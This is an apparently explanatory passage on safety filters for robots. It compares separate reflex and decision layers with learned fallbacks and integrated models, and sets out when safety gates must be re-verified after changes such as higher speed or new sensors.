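Their best argument is that some hazards involve both meaning and motion, and a fixed interface between layers can lose the connection between the two. Kim and colleagues themselves give a good example. A household robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with the rule "no hot objects near children" cancels the plan, and the robot freezes with the pan in its gripper. The reflex layer could have steered round the child, but it has no information that the pan is hot. A single model that processes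 the heat, the child and the arm's movement together might slow down, give the child more room and put the pan somewhere else.

Some researchers are trying to build this ability into one learned filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter that receives a written constraint and adjusts the robot's motion to satisfy it. In collision-avoidance tasks, each tested in 50 scenes, the filter reduced collisions whether it received exact obstacle positions or worked from images. With images alone, however, the collision rate remained high on two tasks, grabbing and wiping. The result supports having one filter both interpret constraints and adjust motion, but such a filter could not yet replace a measured stopping distance.

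Learned controllers may also recover better than hand-built fallbacks, especially in legged robots. Wu and colleagues' filter for the four-legged robot handles 62 measured quantities and controls 12 joints, far beyond the grid method's limit of six. It learned its fallback by practising against an opponent trained to make the robot fail. In ten trials per role against a human opponent, the robot avoided violations in 80% of trials as attacker and 90% as defender. Among the competing policies that tried to reach the other side, the best was trained to handle safety and the task together, and it managed 60% and 80%. Another policy avoided every violation as defender but never won, because it stayed out of the human's way. Ten trials per role is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own method.

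These experiments support a learned fallback more strongly than a single model that does everything. Wu and colleagues keep the filter separate and let it override the task policy. Hamilton and colleagues' results favour integration more. When they tested policies without runtime assurance, those trained only with penalties for violations were consistently among the best. But even policies that do well on average make some errors, and an integrated design has nothing separate to stop them.

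Oh and colleagues show how a robot can use a learned fallback without assuming that it works. In one version of their filter, a network predicted whether each proposed action was safe, and some violations occurred in training. In another, a simulator first ran the proposed action followed by the learned fallback, and the filter allowed the action only if the simulated vehicle came to rest safely. This version had no violations in five training runs on each of two simulated driving tasks. Because the guarantee comes from the simulation check, a worse fallback makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe. On a real robot, the guarantee would depend on the simulator's accuracy, and a walking humanoid would still need a safe resting state.

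### Sharing information but keeping authority separate

As a compromise, the layers could share information about the world while each keeps its own veto. Kim and colleagues propose this for the hot pan. The monitoring layer converts the hazard into a moving keep-out region around the child, with a radius of 1.0 m for a hot object instead of the usual 0.3 m. The decision gate approves the plan if the action gate can maintain that distance. The arm then slows, goes round the child and puts the pan down further away.

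This version of sharing works well because the region is ordinary geometry. Engineers can inspect it and install any learned policy above it, and the reflex layer can enforce it on every command. But engineers must foresee which properties to include. A radius can account for the pan's heat, but not for the fact that the pan is full and will spill if the arm turns sharply. Engineers would have to add a limit on acceleration for that.

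Sharing the policy's internal representation with the gate would give the gate more information and require designers to anticipate less. But it would bring back the common-cause failure, since an image encoder that missed the child would cause errors in both the policy and the gate. Retraining the policy could also change what the gate does, so the operator would have to verify the gate again after every update. The dependency check in Synergistic Simplex offers a partial solution. In the warehouse robot, the gate could use the shared representation to add limits, while the basic stopping distance would still come from a sensor and calculation that the policy does not affect.

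### When the gates need verifying again

Keeping the layers separate does not make verification permanent. According to Oh and colleagues, engineers can compute a filter once and use it with any number of policies, as long as the robot and its surroundings respond to actions in the same way and the same outcomes count as failures. Either of these can change even if the learned policy does not.

| Change | Reflex layer | Decision layer |
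|---|---|---|
| Worn tyres or a new floor coating | Repeat the braking tests and recalculate the distances | Check any speed limit based on the old braking figure |
| Top speed raised from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s | Recalculate the stopping distance and test the brakes | Check that permissions still leave a safe command |
| Distance sensor moved or replaced | Measure its errors, delay and blind areas again | Check any rule that uses the sensor |
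| Faster forklifts on the site | Recalculate the room needed to avoid them | Review the limits for occupied aisles |
| New skill, such as `tidy_bay` | Test it if it involves new loads or movements | Check its manifest and every rule it could evade |
| New stock-control software | No change if its data never reaches this layer | Test how it reports holds, withdrawals and failures |
| Open containers of liquid | Add and test limits on acceleration | Add rules on where the robot may carry them |
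| New language model as judge | Test any limits it passes down | Repeat the tests of its judgement |

Raising the robot's speed by 25%, from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s, increases the room it needs by 26%, from 1.25 to 1.58 m. At the higher speed, it travels 0.38 m before the brakes act and 0.70 m while braking, and the other 0.5 m is its margin. A corner that was just open enough at the old speed would no longer be safe.

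Recalculation may be easier than retuning. A new motor controller could invalidate the look-ahead time that Jäger and colleagues found by trial on their delivery robot, even if the equations stayed the same.

Engineers can avoid constant reverification by checking a range of conditions in advance. If they have tested every load up to 800 kg, a different pallet within that limit doesn't require a new check. The operator then has to watch for gradual changes, for example by comparing the deceleration in each hard stop with the value the engineers assumed.

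A change to the filter can also affect a policy that learned with it. If the site raises the margin around trolleys from 0.5 m to 0.8 m, the engineers can recalculate the limits without examining the policy. But a policy that learned to pass trolleys at 0.5 m may keep proposing a route that the filter blocks, so somebody has to test whether the robot can still finish its deliveries.
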